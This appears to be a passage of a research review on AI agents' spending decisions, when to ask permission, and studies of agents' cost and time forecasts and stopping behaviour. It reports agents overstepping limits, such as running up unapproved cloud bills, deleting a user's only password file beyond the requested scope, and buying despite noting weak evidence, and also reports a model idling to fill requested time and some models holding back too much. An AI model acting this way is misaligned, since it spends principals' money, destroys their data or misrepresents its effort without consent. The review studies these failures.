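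A single run can take much more effort than average. Hay and colleagues show that an agent following the best policy will occasionally spend more on a decision than the decision was worth, because the evidence stays evenly balanced and one more test keeps looking worthwhile. Each step makes sense, but a principal who sees the total could reasonably object. The agent can therefore use the marginal rule to judge whether more work is sensible, but it still needs an estimate of the principal's limit to know whether it has permission.

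### Estimating a limit nobody stated

Human agents have always had to guess at limits like this, and the law has a test for it. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has authority to act if it reasonably believes, at the time, that the principal wants it to. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a teaching text, says that someone told to drive a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's behalf because the trip requires it. Someone hired to buy rare books may sign a purchase contract, but not one that gives up the principal's right to a trial over an unrelated injury. The test is better at settling what an agent may buy than how much it may spend. The driver can certainly buy petrol, but may have to think harder about a $400 tow.

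An agent can start estimating how much to spend from the value at stake. Suppose slow pages lose the shop about $30 a day. A repair is then worth about $900 over the next month, and spending more would be hard to justify. But if a freelancer would diagnose the problem for $150, most owners would hire the freelancer rather than pay an agent much more, however large their losses. The usual price of the work therefore often matters more than its value.

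The limit also depends on the principal's means and habits. An owner who pays $40 a month for hosting and once questioned a $12 charge probably has a lower limit than a company with a large cloud contract. The wording of the request can change the estimate considerably. "Find out why the website is slow" is a request for a diagnosis, while "get it working by Friday, whatever it takes" allows much more. A deadline justifies extra spending only if the cheaper method would miss it, and in the DN42 case it wouldn't have. The agent can also spend more freely when the owner can undo the spending. A monitoring tool on a monthly plan puts one month's fee at risk, whereas an annual contract commits the owner to twelve.

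An agent should use these clues to estimate, for each amount, the chance that the owner would refuse if asked. For the slow website, that chance might be 2% at $6, 15% at $50, 60% at $300 and close to 100% at $2,000. If the agent instead settles on a single limit of $200, it will treat a $190 purchase as safe, although the owner might well refuse it. The chance of refusal also depends on what the money buys, since an owner who would pay $50 for a diagnostic tool may refuse to spend $50 on tokens for a report nobody asked for.

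### When to ask

The estimate leads directly to a rule for asking permission. Let *r* be the chance that the principal would refuse, *L* the loss if the agent spends money that the principal would have refused, and *k* the cost of interrupting. Going ahead without asking has an expected cost of *r* × *L*. Asking costs *k* whatever the answer. The agent should therefore ask when

*r* × *L* > *k*.

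Suppose an interruption costs the owner $1 (two minutes at $30 an hour), and the owner regards any purchase they would have refused as a complete loss. A $6 purchase with a 2% chance of refusal has an expected loss of 12 cents, so the agent should make it without asking. A $300 purchase with a 60% chance of refusal has an expected loss of $180, so the agent should ask first. The agent should ask when the chance of refusal is above about 17% for a $6 purchase, or above a third of one per cent for a $300 purchase.

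The loss can be smaller or larger than the purchase price. If the owner can cancel the $300 of servers within the hour and lose only $5, the expected loss falls to $3, which is still just enough to justify a question. The loss can exceed the price because an owner who finds an unwelcome charge may stop trusting the agent with anything.

The agent can also drop the idea without asking. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to put meetings in the calendar. It estimated the probability that the user wanted help, did nothing if the probability was low, acted if it was high and asked if it was in between. Users could set the two thresholds. If an agent drops a purchase that the owner would have approved, the owner loses the benefit. Suppose the $300 purchase would bring a net benefit of $100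 and asking costs $1. The agent should ask unless the chance of refusal is above 99%, because the expected benefit of asking is then less than $1.

An agent can unintentionally bypass the rule by applying it to one payment at a time. The Codex agent's requests cost 24 cents each on average. Even with a 60% chance of refusal, the expected loss on one request is about 14 cents, so the agent would have spent the full $453 without ever asking. Applied to the whole plan, the rule gives an expected loss of $272. The agent therefore has to add up the spending it is about to commit to before deciding whether to ask.

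Interruptions also vary a good deal in how disruptive they are. Wang and colleagues assign separate costs to notifying a person, the person's answer and the delay. An agent with other work can ask early and carry on while it waits, which removes much of the delay. It may also find the answer by looking up what the principal bought last time, and can then withdraw the question. When several agents share one supervisor, a question from one holds up the others. In simulations, a policy that took account of this had costs 18% to 31% lower on average than three common rules for when to ask.

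Some evidence suggests that people like being asked at well-chosen moments. Zhou, Roy and Gupta (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, had 48 people supervise agents and repair their mistakes. A decision-theoretic model chose when the agent should pause for confirmation. Most participants (81%) preferred this to a single check at the end, and it reduced task completion time by 13.54%. The model minimised time and did not include money, so the result supports the general approach more than any particular spending threshold.

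### Other people's time

A principal can agree to spend their own money, but not a stranger's time or money. The AI Village agents that sent thank-you emails were close to the case of free search, in which an agent has no reason to stop. If the recipients lost ten hours between them, that time was worth $300 at $30 an hour. An agent should include the value of other people's time in the cost of each step, even if its principal wouldn't care.

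The rule for asking works badly here, because a question to a stranger is itself an interruption. The agent has to estimate beforehand whether the recipient would accept the message. It can often look this up, as with DN42's customs for scans or the contributor guidelines that many software projects publish.

Suppose a maintainer needs half an hour, or $15 worth of time, to check a security report, and learning of a real flaw is worth $500 to the project. A report is then worth receiving only if it has more than a 3% chance of being right. If the agent can raise that chance from 1% to 50% by first spending $2 on tokens to reproduce the flaw, it should. An agent that skips this step to save its principal $2 passes the cost on to the maintainer. If a project refuses all reports written by AI, an agent should respect that, even when a report would be worth the maintainer's time.

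The burden also depends on what other agents are doing. Wang and colleagues prove that no policy can make the best use of one person's attention if it handles each task separately. Their solution relies on a central controller, which a company could set up for the agents its own staff use. But nobody coordinates the agents that write to a well-known programmer, so someone who would welcome one message may get forty in a day.

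### When the sums aren't worth doing

Simon would probably have doubted much of this arithmetic. He accepted that there would be an "optimal degree of persistence" if the benefits and costs of searching could be measured in the same units, but he thought that people generally don't know these quantities. His example is someone selling a house, who sets a high price, watches what offers come in and gradually adjusts the price.

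An agent can often manage without knowing the odds at the start. In *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative*, Adam (1999) found that reservation prices remain the best guide for many searchers who learn about the options as they go. Rough figures are often enough. In the packaging example, holding out for anything from $60 to $90 leaves the owner within $5 of the best possible result. An estimate wrong by a factor of ten would still have ruled out the DN42 agent's machines. The decision is harder when the principal doesn't know what the result is worth, as with an open-ended request to research a competitor. The agent can then only do a modest amount of work and show the principal what it has found.

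A more serious objection is that working out how much effort a task deserves also takes effort. Russell and Subramanian note that this calculation is often harder than the original problem. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, prove that several simple versions are NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. For an agent whose output costs $50 per million tokens, 2,000 tokens of thought about whether to continue cost ten cents. That adds little to a $300 purchase, but doing it before every three-cent step would more than quadruple the cost of each step.

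Russell and Subramanian propose evaluating the agent's program as a whole instead of each decision it makes. A developer can then do the calculations once and give the agent a rule that takes little computation to follow, such as "Try three times, then report the problem." With the odds assumed earlier for the accounting agent, this rule would repair 70% of the records, compared with at most 80% for unlimited attempts, and would never make more than three calls on one record. The same rule does badly in other situations. An agent might reasonably try fifty times to reach an overloaded website if the attempts are free and well spaced, but it shouldn't retry a payment even once if the first may have gone through.

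Some tasks deserve a great deal of effort. In the packaging example, if the largest possible saving is *M* and each quote costs *c*, the expected number of quotes is √(*M*/2*c*). At $2 per quote, a contract with up to $10,000 at stake would justify about 50 quotes, ten times as many as one with up to $100 at stake. Weitzman's result about long shots also supports this, since a small chance of a very large reward can justify a search that will probably fail. An agent that habitually stops early would serve its principal badly in these cases.

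The marginal rule can make an agent stop too early if the agent looks only one step ahead. Hay and colleagues show that continuing is always right when the next step alone is worth the resources it uses, but that it can also be right when the next step isn't, because changing a decision often takes several steps. Someone looking for a rare software fault may learn nothing from the first twenty tests and find the cause only by comparing them all. For work like this, the agent has to weigh the resources needed for the whole series of steps against the likely result, and it will often be worth asking the principal before committing that much.

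## Can agents tell what a task will cost and when to stop?

To judge whether each step is worth the resources it uses, an agent has to know roughly how much work remains and whether the task can still succeed. In 2026 researchers began measuring how well agents judge this, mostly on programming tasks, where token use is easy to record.

### The same task, four times

Bai and colleagues had eight models attempt each of 500 programming tasks four times. The tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in open-source software, with tests that show whether a fix works. The models were Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Coder, all from 2025.

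Across four runs of the same task, the run that used the most tokens used about twice as many as the run that used the fewest, on average, and 30 times as many in the most extreme case. Someone who repeats a task should therefore expect a difference much closer to twofold. But the tasks that used the most tokens also varied most from run to run, so the highest totals are the hardest to predict.

When Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs of each task by token cost, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest to the second cheapest and then levelled off. In the most expensive runs, the agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. This doesn't prove that a bigger budget is useless, because going wrong itself makes a run longer.

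*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) is a fairer test because it fixes the amount of work in advance, telling agents how long to work on each of 222 tasks. When asked to work for the longest time, GPT-6 Astra ran about 12 times longer than when asked to work for the shortest, but it spent some of that time waiting and scored higher on only 23% of the tasks.

How difficult a task looks to a person is a poor guide to how many tokens an agent will use on it. Bai and colleagues compared agents' token use on SWE-bench tasks with professional developers' existing estimates of how long each task would take a person. The rank correlation (Kendall's) was 0.32, where 1 means the two rankings match and 0 means they are unrelated. Of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. A principal can therefore learn fairly little about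 an agent's token use from what a freelancer would charge for the same job.

Token use also depends on the model. Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. The models ranked in much the same order on the 230 tasks that all of them solved, so giving up on hard problems doesn't fully explain the lower token use.

### Forecasts before the work starts

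Bai and colleagues also asked each agent to forecast its own token use. The agent could read the files and run the existing tests, but had to return an estimate instead of a repair. The highest correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39, for the tokens that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote. That correlation accounts for about 15% of the variation. All eight models tended to guess low, especially for the tokens they would read, where forecasts stayed within a narrow range while actual use reached the millions.

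The instructions contained a worked example with a total of about 1.27 million tokens, which might have pulled the estimates towards that number. Bai and colleagues therefore repeated the test without the example, but only on Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, because most of the other models no longer followed the instructions reliably. The example had evidently improved the estimates, since without it they fell even further below actual use and the correlations dropped to between 0.12 and 0.21.

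A forecast also costs money. For Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, the forecast cost more than twice as much as the task itself. For Sonnet 4.5 it cost about a third as much as the task, and for GPT-5.2 less than 6% as much.

*TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and compared their forecasts with a simple baseline, the median of past runs, which gives the same forecast for every task. On SWE-bench, GPT-5.4's error was 6% lower than the baseline's, averaged over four kinds of forecast, some of them for a single request to the model. That is a small improvement for an agent that had inspected the code.

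The agents were also overconfident. Ouyang and colleagues asked them for ranges that should contain the actual total 90% of the time, but the ranges given before the start contained it only 52.7% of the time. For forecasts of the remaining cost made during the run, the figure was 77.0%.

TokenCast is a small statistical model that learns from records of past runs. Before a run started, its ranges contained the actual total 82.0% of the time, mainly because they were more than twice as wide. Its central forecasts were on average slightly worse than those of the best alternative before the run, but about 28% better once the run had begun. Much of what determines the total seems to become clear only after the agent has started work.

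### Asking again at every step

If forecasts improve during a run, it makes sense to ask for them repeatedly. Lin and colleagues did this with recorded runs. They let an agent work on a task without a budget limit and logged what each turn used. They then showed the same model the first turn, told it how much it had used so far and asked how much more it would need to finish within a set budget. The model had to give a range or answer "impossible". They repeated the question with the first two turns, then the first three, and so on until just before the end. Because they asked the questions after the run, answering them didn't affect it.

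For successful runs, a predicted range scored zero if it didn't contain the number of tokens the run went on to use. Otherwise, it scored 1 minus the ratio of the range's width to that number.

| Model's answer | Contains 1,000? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 900 to 1,100 | Yes | 0.8 |
| 700 to 1,300 | Yes | 0.4 |
| 400 to 1,600 | Yes | 0 |
| 500 to 900 | No | 0 |
| Impossible | No range given | 0 |

A model therefore couldn't score well by giving a range wide enough to contain almost anything.

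Lin and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3 235B. Each model worked in four environments: SWE-bench, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, a question-answering task with a search tool (Search-R1), and a simulated warehouse business with limits on money, time and storage. In all 20 pairings of model and environment, wrong estimates were more often too low than too high.

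Models that were good at a task weren't necessarily good at estimating its cost. On SWE-bench, Opus 4.7 solved the most tasks, but its estimated ranges contained the actual remaining cost only 30.3% of the time. GPT-5.2 solved fewer tasks, but its ranges contained the actual remaining cost 44.3% of the time. In the warehouse, the models mostly estimated storage use better than a straight-line projection from past use did, but the projection was often about as good for money. The models ran with low or no reasoning effort, so more reasoning might have improved these results.

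The warnings also came late. In runs that eventually failed, the models still rated success as possible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget had been used. That share dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

Lin and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to make these judgments on Sokoban. Before training, it correctly judged whether a task was still possible 25.5% of the time, on a test split evenly between possible and impossible cases. After training on correct answers, this rose to about 90%. The model did worse at predicting ranges, which contained the actual figure 10.5% of the time at first and at most 47% after a further stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises and is rewarded for good answers.

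The same model exceeded that 47% on Search-R1, where it reached 56.7%, and for costs in the warehouse, where it reached 78.5%. Training it to give very wide ranges raised the figure on Sokoban above 90%, but the midpoints of those ranges were typically wrong by about 170%. On SWE-bench, the environment most like paid work, the trained model gave no ranges that could be scored. Models trained in one environment kept only 17% to 36% of their score in another.

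### Stopping when the outlook is poor

A model's warning that a task is impossible can save tokens even when it comes late. Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if each run had ended the first time the model gave a verdict of "impossible". Stopping there would have saved from 28% (Opus 4.7) to 64% (GPT-5.2) of the tokens in failed runs, while lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. These figures are totals across environments, and results differed widely from one environment to another.

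| Environment | Tokens saved in failed runs, by model | Wrong verdicts of "impossible", by model |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0% to 19% | 0% to 1.2% |
| Sokoban | 11% to 48% | 0% to 1.5% |
| SWE-bench | 7% to 51% | 0% |
| Warehouse | 42% to 91% | 3.9% to 14.8% |

The warehouse test produced the largest savings and most of the wrong verdicts. It is also the least natural of the four tests, because Lin and colleagues chose its cash targets and budgets so that half the cases would fail. The SWE-bench figures are more encouraging, although each model had only 18 to 40 failed runs there. All the savings figures exclude the resources used to ask for a verdict at every turn.

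The value of the work determines whether the rule is worth using. Suppose a third of runs fail, a failed run costs $6, and the rule saves 45% of that while lowering the success rate by three percentage points. On average, the rule saves 90 cents per run and loses 3% of the value of a finished job, so it breaks even when the job is worth $30. If a diagnosis of the slow website is worth $200 to the shop owner, the rule loses $6 to save 90 cents. In that case, an agent that judges it should stop should instead report back and let the owner decide whether to continue, since asking costs the owner only about a dollar.

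The case for stopping is much stronger when a task can't succeed however long the agent works. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) reports that agents used 2.3 to 5.0 times as many tokens when they carried on until such a task failed as when they stopped early. But these tasks are difficult to recognise. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of similar tasks, where the agent should complete one and decline to act on the other. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 59.5% accuracy on the pairs. On average, the models were 21 percentage points better at acting than at holding back.

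### Estimates of time

Agents' forecasts of time can err in the opposite direction. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked models how long each of 68 short tasks would take them. GPT-5's typical estimate was about six times the actual duration, and GPT-4o's was nearly four times. Two small open models guessed somewhat low, and their estimates had no meaningful relation to the actual durations.

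Newer models forecast their time better, but still not well. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra to forecast how long they would take on each of the 222 tasks, then timed them without requesting a duration. The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three, but the median run took 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol. Individual forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 2.6 for Fable, 2.9 for Astra and 3.8 for Sol.

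Sol's forecasts were about three times too long for both short and long tasks, so dividing them by three would remove much of the error. The token forecasts, which were too low, can't be corrected as easily because they hardly rose when actual use did.

Garikaparthi's explanation is that training data contains information about how long tasks take people, but models can't measure their own speed, which depends on the hardware and the network. This is plausible, though newer models don't simply repeat human times. In a preliminary test by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, Fable 5 and Sol estimated that tasks would take a skilled person three to four times longer than they would take the models.

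Judging time already spent is much easier if the agent has a clock. When its record included timestamps, Sol typically estimated how long it had worked to within 7%. Without timestamps and similar clues, its estimates were off by a factor of more than five. An agent with a deadline should therefore check the time instead of estimating it.

Astra was also good at keeping to a requested duration, finishing within 5% of it in 63% of its runs, compared with 39% for Sol and 4% for Fable. But in 14 of the 158 Astra runs whose transcripts could be classified, the agent appeared to finish the task and then slept until the time was nearly up. Fable mostly took as long as the task needed. When asked to work 16 times longer, it worked 1.9 times longer. Fable's approach is probably better for an owner who only wants the slow website diagnosed.

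### Why forecasts run low and runs go on

Lin and colleagues showed that the models were optimistic and slow to recognise failure, but their tests don't show why. One possible explanation is sunk effort. People often persist with a failing project because of what they have already put into it, and the models may do the same.

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, looked for something similar in agents that answer questions by searching documents. They gave each agent a made-up record of ten earlier steps that led to a dead end. For comparison, they used an equally long record of irrelevant steps. Eight of the nine models were less likely to switch to a productive line of search after the dead end than after the irrelevant steps. In seven of them, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, the drop was 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points, and they still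 switched in more than 80% of runs. Qwen3-Next switched in only 23.5% of runs after the dead end, compared with 87% after the irrelevant steps.

Xiao and Yu also tried telling the agent that another assistant had taken the earlier steps, which made no detectable difference. This counts against the idea that agents persist because they have invested their own effort. They may instead be continuing the pattern of the earlier steps, but the experiment didn't test that. It also involved no money, so it is only indirect evidence about spending.

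Growing context could explain some of the underestimates of token use. An agent that needs twice as many steps as it expected reads nearly four times as many tokens. Large files also raise the total. An agent that opens a 10,000-token log with 30 requests still to go rereads the log with each request, which adds 300,000 tokens.

Ouyang and colleagues' forecasting model became less accurate when they removed its measure of context growth. This shows that context growth helps predict cost, but not that agents overlook it in their own forecasts. Overlooking it also can't fully explain why agents' forecasts are too optimistic, because Lin and colleagues left rereading out of their token counts and the models still guessed too low.

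Agents may also not recognise when they have failed. Bai and colleagues found that the models generally used more tokens on the 100 tasks that all of them failed than on the 230 that all of them solved. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used under half a million more, while Kimi K2 used about two million more. Bai and colleagues suggest that the models have no reliable way to recognise an unsolvable task, but this is conjecture, as the failed tasks may just have needed more work.

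Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more directly in *Knowing When to Stop*. They took software repairs that an agent could normally complete and added an obstacle, such as a source folder the agent had no permission to change. For each type of obstacle, they wrote rules to identify the step at which the agent's own results showed that it needed outside help. The agent reached that point in 98.6% of the runs with a lasting obstacle, after seven or eight steps on average. It then made about 39 more tool calls on average, and in about a third of runs it used all 80 steps it was allowed.

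Like the accounting agent, these agents had enough evidence to stop. When Chen and colleagues gave them a tool for handing the problem to a person, the share that used up all their steps fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. Many of the agents could evidently stop once they had an accepted way to. But the rules only identify what the agent's record contained, so some models may have had the evidence without drawing the conclusion. The models also differed widely. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra made only 10 or 11 further calls and never ran out of steps.

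### What an agent can quote

Suppose the shop owner asks what it will cost to find out why the website is slow, and the agent answers "$2". If the agent based that figure on an estimate of its own token use, it is probably too low, and a second run of the same job might cost twice as much. It would be more honest for the agent to give a range, but a wider one than it first thinks of. The results of Ouyang and colleagues suggest that a range an agent gives with 90% confidence before starting could be wrong almost half the time.

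Records of similar jobs are a better basis for a quote. On a new type of task, TokenCast's errors were at first 31% to 47% larger than those of the agents' own forecasts, but they were 15% to 18% smaller once it had 20 examples of that type. A business that gives its agent the same kind of work every week could collect 20 examples fairly soon, but the shop owner probably couldn't, because the website is rarely slow.

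The agent can also quote in stages. It might offer to read the logs for about 50 cents, then price the rest once it knows more about the fault. This suits the finding that forecasts improve once work has begun, and it limits what the owner pays for a job that proves hopeless. For a very small job, even the first quote may not be worth its cost. If the forecast costs a third as much as the task, as it did for Sonnet 4.5, the agent may as well start.

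None of the token studies tested Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra, so those models may forecast their token use better than the published results suggest, though their time forecasts give some reason to doubt this.

Even a perfect token forecast wouldn't have warned JertLinc about the $6,531 cloud bill for the DN42 scan. Apart from the simulated warehouse, these studies didn't ask agents to forecast such spending. Some of it should be easier to predict than tokens. Cloud providers publish hourly prices, so an agent that plans to rent five machines for a week can work out the bill before ordering them. At a little over $2 an hour each, the machines would cost about $1,800, which the agent could have told JertLinc on the first day.

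## Do agents work out the spending limits people would set?

Even if the DN42 agent had quoted $1,800 for a week of servers, it would still have had to judge whether JertLinc was willing to pay that. Researchers can't test this kind of judgment without knowing what people would allow, and very few have asked people about money. The most direct comparison comes from Shimizu and colleagues, who asked sixteen models and fifteen people about the same purchases.

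### One purchase in many versions

Each clothing case starts from a real shopper whose Amazon reviews show a recurring worry, such as shoes that pinch. A card lists the shopper's history and request, along with a product and its return policy, price and availability. In the most favourable version, the product suits the shopper's taste, its description settles the worry, a return costs about $8, the item is in stock, and the price is 60% of a ceiling the shopper has set. Shimizu and colleagues then changed one detail at a time. They removed the reassuring description, made the reviews contradict each other, made the sale final, raised or lowered the price, or said that stock was low. A few versions combined two changes. A second set of cases used hotel bookings.

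The fifteen people played the shopper and chose the most they would let an agent do without checking with them. The options were to not buy, to confirm first, or to buy automatically. One person judged all 270 cases and the others judged 60 each. The models read the same facts and picked an action. The newest were GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, and the results don't cover Claude or the GPT-6 models.

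The standard instructions pushed the models towards buying. They said that the shopper had delegated the purchase and didn't want to hear from the agent unless it was truly necessary. They also said that an agent that only recommended something would leave the task unfinished. Shimizu and colleagues chose this wording because an agent that has to make suggestions never reaches the decision they wanted to study. To see how much the wording mattered, they also tried neutral instructions with five requests from the shopper. The most cautious request told the agent to ask if there was any doubt, and the most permissive told it to buy the best match without checking.

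### What made the models hold back

Price had almost no effect on whether the models bought the item until it exceeded the ceiling. Under the three more permissive requests, they bought the otherwise favourable item in 91% to 99% of cases, whether it cost 12% of the ceiling or 90%. When it cost 120% of the ceiling, they bought it in 0.4% of cases, and even models that had always bought it below the ceiling stopped.

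The models can become less willing to buy as the price rises. When the shopper asked them to check whenever they were unsure, they bought in 72% of the clothing cases at the lowest price and in 49% at the price just under the ceiling. Without that request, they treated the ceiling as permission to spend anything up to it. This isn't clearly a mistake, because the shopper named the figure and people disagreed about price too.

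Other details mattered more, but the size of their effect depended on the shopper's wording. The table shows how often the models did not buy on their own.

| Change to the favourable case | Held back, most cautious request | Held back, most permissive request |
|---|---|---|
| Clothes, description doesn't settle the worry | 100% | 60% |
| Hotels, description doesn't settle the worry | 98% | 59% |
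| Clothes, sale is final | 92% | 17% |
| Hotels, booking is non-refundable | 81% | 10% |

Of all the changes, people agreed most about final sales, and nearly all wanted the agent to confirm first. Under the most permissive request, the models usually went ahead. But people judged each case only once, so their answers don't reflect the differences between the five requests. A shopper who says "don't bother checking with me" has arguably allowed more than the fifteen people had in mind.

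In some of these purchases, the models noticed the problem and bought anyway. They had to report how good the evidence was as well as choose an action, and in 60% of the purchases they made on weak evidence, they had reported that the evidence was missing or contradictory. A separate, cheaper model that saw only the shopper's worry and the product description caught all of these weak-evidence purchases. However, the cards stated the relevant facts plainly, and a real shop page might not.

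The models also bought 89% of the items that the card described as a poor match for the shopper's taste. About a quarter of people would not have bought those items, nearly half wanted to confirm first, and the rest would have let the agent go ahead.

### Too far and not far enough

To compare the models with people, Shimizu and colleagues ranked the three answers from not buying, to confirming first, to buying, and counted how many steps each model went beyond each person's answer. Suppose a model buys an item. Of five people, one would have allowed the purchase, three would have wanted to confirm it first and one would not have bought the item. The model has gone 0, 1, 1, 1 and 2 steps too far, an average of one step.

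Under the most permissive request, GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3-Next-80B and Llama 4 Scout went more than 0.85 steps beyond what people would have allowed, on average. The Gemini models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 overreached least but were the most likely to stop short of that limit, by as much as 0.61 steps on average.

The most common answer from people was that they wanted to be asked, in about half of cases, but under the standard instructions the models asked the shopper in only 4%. The instructions discouraged questions, which must explain part of this gap. Still, the models mostly bought or gave up when a question would have avoided both mistakes.

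### How much people differ

Even when everything favoured buying, 37 of 63 answers did not allow an automatic purchase. Four ruled out the purchase, and 33 allowed it only after confirmation. Some of the people who asked to confirm may have done so mainly because they wanted to make the decision themselves, rather than because they doubted the product. The Codex developer felt similarly about the metered key.

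Agreement between people depended on what had changed. Two people judging the same case gave the same answer 71% of the time when the sale was final, 39% when the price had changed, and 34% when the item was a poor match for the shopper's taste. If they had chosen among the three answers at random, they would have agreed about 33% of the time. People also allowed automatic purchases twice as often for hotels (50%) as for clothes (25%).

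*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found a similar split over small purchases that nobody had requested. Depending on how the approval system worked, 35% to 61% of the people asked approved $12 of travel insurance, and 32% to 61% approved a $25 airport lounge pass.

To test whether this disagreement only reflected careless answers, Shimizu and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to some of each person's answers and used it to predict the rest. With 30 to 40 answers from each person, the model predicted whether that person would allow an automatic purchase with a median accuracy of 79%, ranging from 61% to 93% across individuals.

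The 79% is less impressive than it looks because a person who rarely allows automatic purchases is easy to predict. In a related comparison, always guessing each person's most common answer was right 68% of the time on average. The best single pairing of an AI model with one of the five requests was right 72% of the time, and a statistical model fitted mainly to the person's own answers reached 82%, a moderate improvement. Since people's answers helped predict their other answers, at least some of the disagreement reflects lasting differences between people rather than carelessness. How steady those differences are is unknown because nobody judged the same case twice.

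If the shop's agent makes three purchases a month and the owner rules on each, collecting forty answers will take about a year. What the agent learns may also apply only to one kind of purchase. For the one person who judged every case, the statistical model's predictions were right 83% to 91% of the time when it learned from and predicted the same category, either clothes or hotels. When it learned from one and predicted the other, they were right only 31% to 32% of the time, no better than guessing among three answers. If the result holds for other people, an owner's decisions about packaging would be little help in predicting how much the agent may spend on servers.

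These results come from fifteen people in the researchers' own circles, who played shoppers and had no money at stake. Two of them were authors, though the main results hold without those two. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to the general public, but a wider group would probably disagree at least as much.

### A budget and a second bill

*Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) gave twelve models small amounts of real digital currency, whereas the shopping study involved no real purchases. In each of 80 payment tasks, a client asks for something like the combined value of several companies, sets a budget for buying data and requests an expense report. The agent buys figures from simulated sellers, sometimes for a tenth of a cent each. A run succeeds only if the answer, the payments and the expense report all pass automatic checks.

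The agents handled written budgets well. In the 27 tasks where the main difficulty was getting the data within budget, 304 of 324 runs succeeded, and seven of the twelve models succeeded every time. The 20 failures may not all be due to overspending, since a wrong answer also counts as a failure.

The agents did much worse with an expectation that the client seems to have left out, which was not to pay twice for the same data. Some sellers asked for a second payment, and agents paid again in 52 of 108 encounters. The payment instructions that Chen, Hsieh and Fu print give a budget of 2.4 cents but don't mention paying twice, presumably because few clients would think to mention it.

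The contrast is clearest in Claude Sonnet 5.5, which succeeded in all 27 budget tasks but paid all nine of the repeat charges it encountered. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine. An agent has to check its own receipts to spot a repeat charge, so some models may have paid because they didn't check carefully. But if Sonnet 5.5 had paid only because of occasional lapses, it would probably have refused at least one charge.

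These totals aren't directly comparable, because one counts whole tasks and the other counts single requests for payment. The repeat charge was also a trap set by a dishonest seller, so it tests wariness as well as thrift. In the example that Chen, Hsieh and Fu describe in most detail, the two conflict. Opus 5.5 refused a repeat charge of a tenth of a cent and bought the same sheet from another seller for one cent. It spent 2.2 cents in total and passed. Sonnet 5.5 paid the repeat charge, spent 1.3 cents in total and failed. A client who cared only about the bill would have preferred Sonnet's run, although an agent that always pays twice would become expensive once sellers noticed.

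Agents did better on other unstated expectations. When a seller quoted more than its own list price, agents paid in 60 of 343 encounters (17.5%). The best of the newest models avoided nearly all the traps. GPT-6 Astra met 127 and avoided them all. Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon each accepted one wrong delivery but never paid twice or above the list price. A principal can therefore avoid much of the difficulty by choosing the right model.

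The written budget capped payments to sellers but not spending on tokens, which made up most of each run's cost. On a separate set of 76 research questions, Fable 5.2 spent an average of about two-thirds of a cent on data and $2.20 on tokens. Models with similar success rates also differed widely in cost. Across the payment tasks, Fable 5.2 succeeded in 98.8% of runs at an average total cost of $1.43, while GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded in 97.5% at 26 cents. A client paying for the tokens might also have had a limit in mind for them, but the benchmark didn't test for one.

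The authors work for BlockRun, which has a commercial interest in agents that pay for things. BlockRun sells access to AI models by the request and lists other services that agents can pay for, according to *BlockRun*, an entry in the partner directory of the payment company Circle. All the models in the study also worked through a gateway run by BlockRun. Each model attempted each task only once, so small differences between models may be luck.

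### When nobody writes down the scope

Researchers have studied unstated limits more closely in programming than in shopping. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary requests in folders containing things the user would want left alone. In one test, the user asked the agent to tidy a folder that held some obvious rubbish and an old file with the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A careful agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest, but several agents deleted the passwords as well.

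Qu and colleagues wrote 76 such requests in two versions, identical except that one included a short passage on what the user had agreed to. With the passage, Claude Code running the model GLM-4.6 never went out of scope. Without it, the agent did so in 13 of the 76 cases (17.1%). Removing the passage raised the rate from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the same product, and from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7.

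The effect almost disappeared in a larger test. Qu and colleagues ran 500 scenarios that varied five features at once, including how clearly the request marked the boundary. With GLM-4.6, the agent went out of scope in 14.4% of cases when nothing marked the boundary and in 11.8% when the request stated it outright. Stating the boundary therefore didn't guarantee that the agent would respect it, and the 2.6-point gap could easily be chance. They regard the 17.1-point rise as an upper bound, for a set of tasks that are especially sensitive to such wording.

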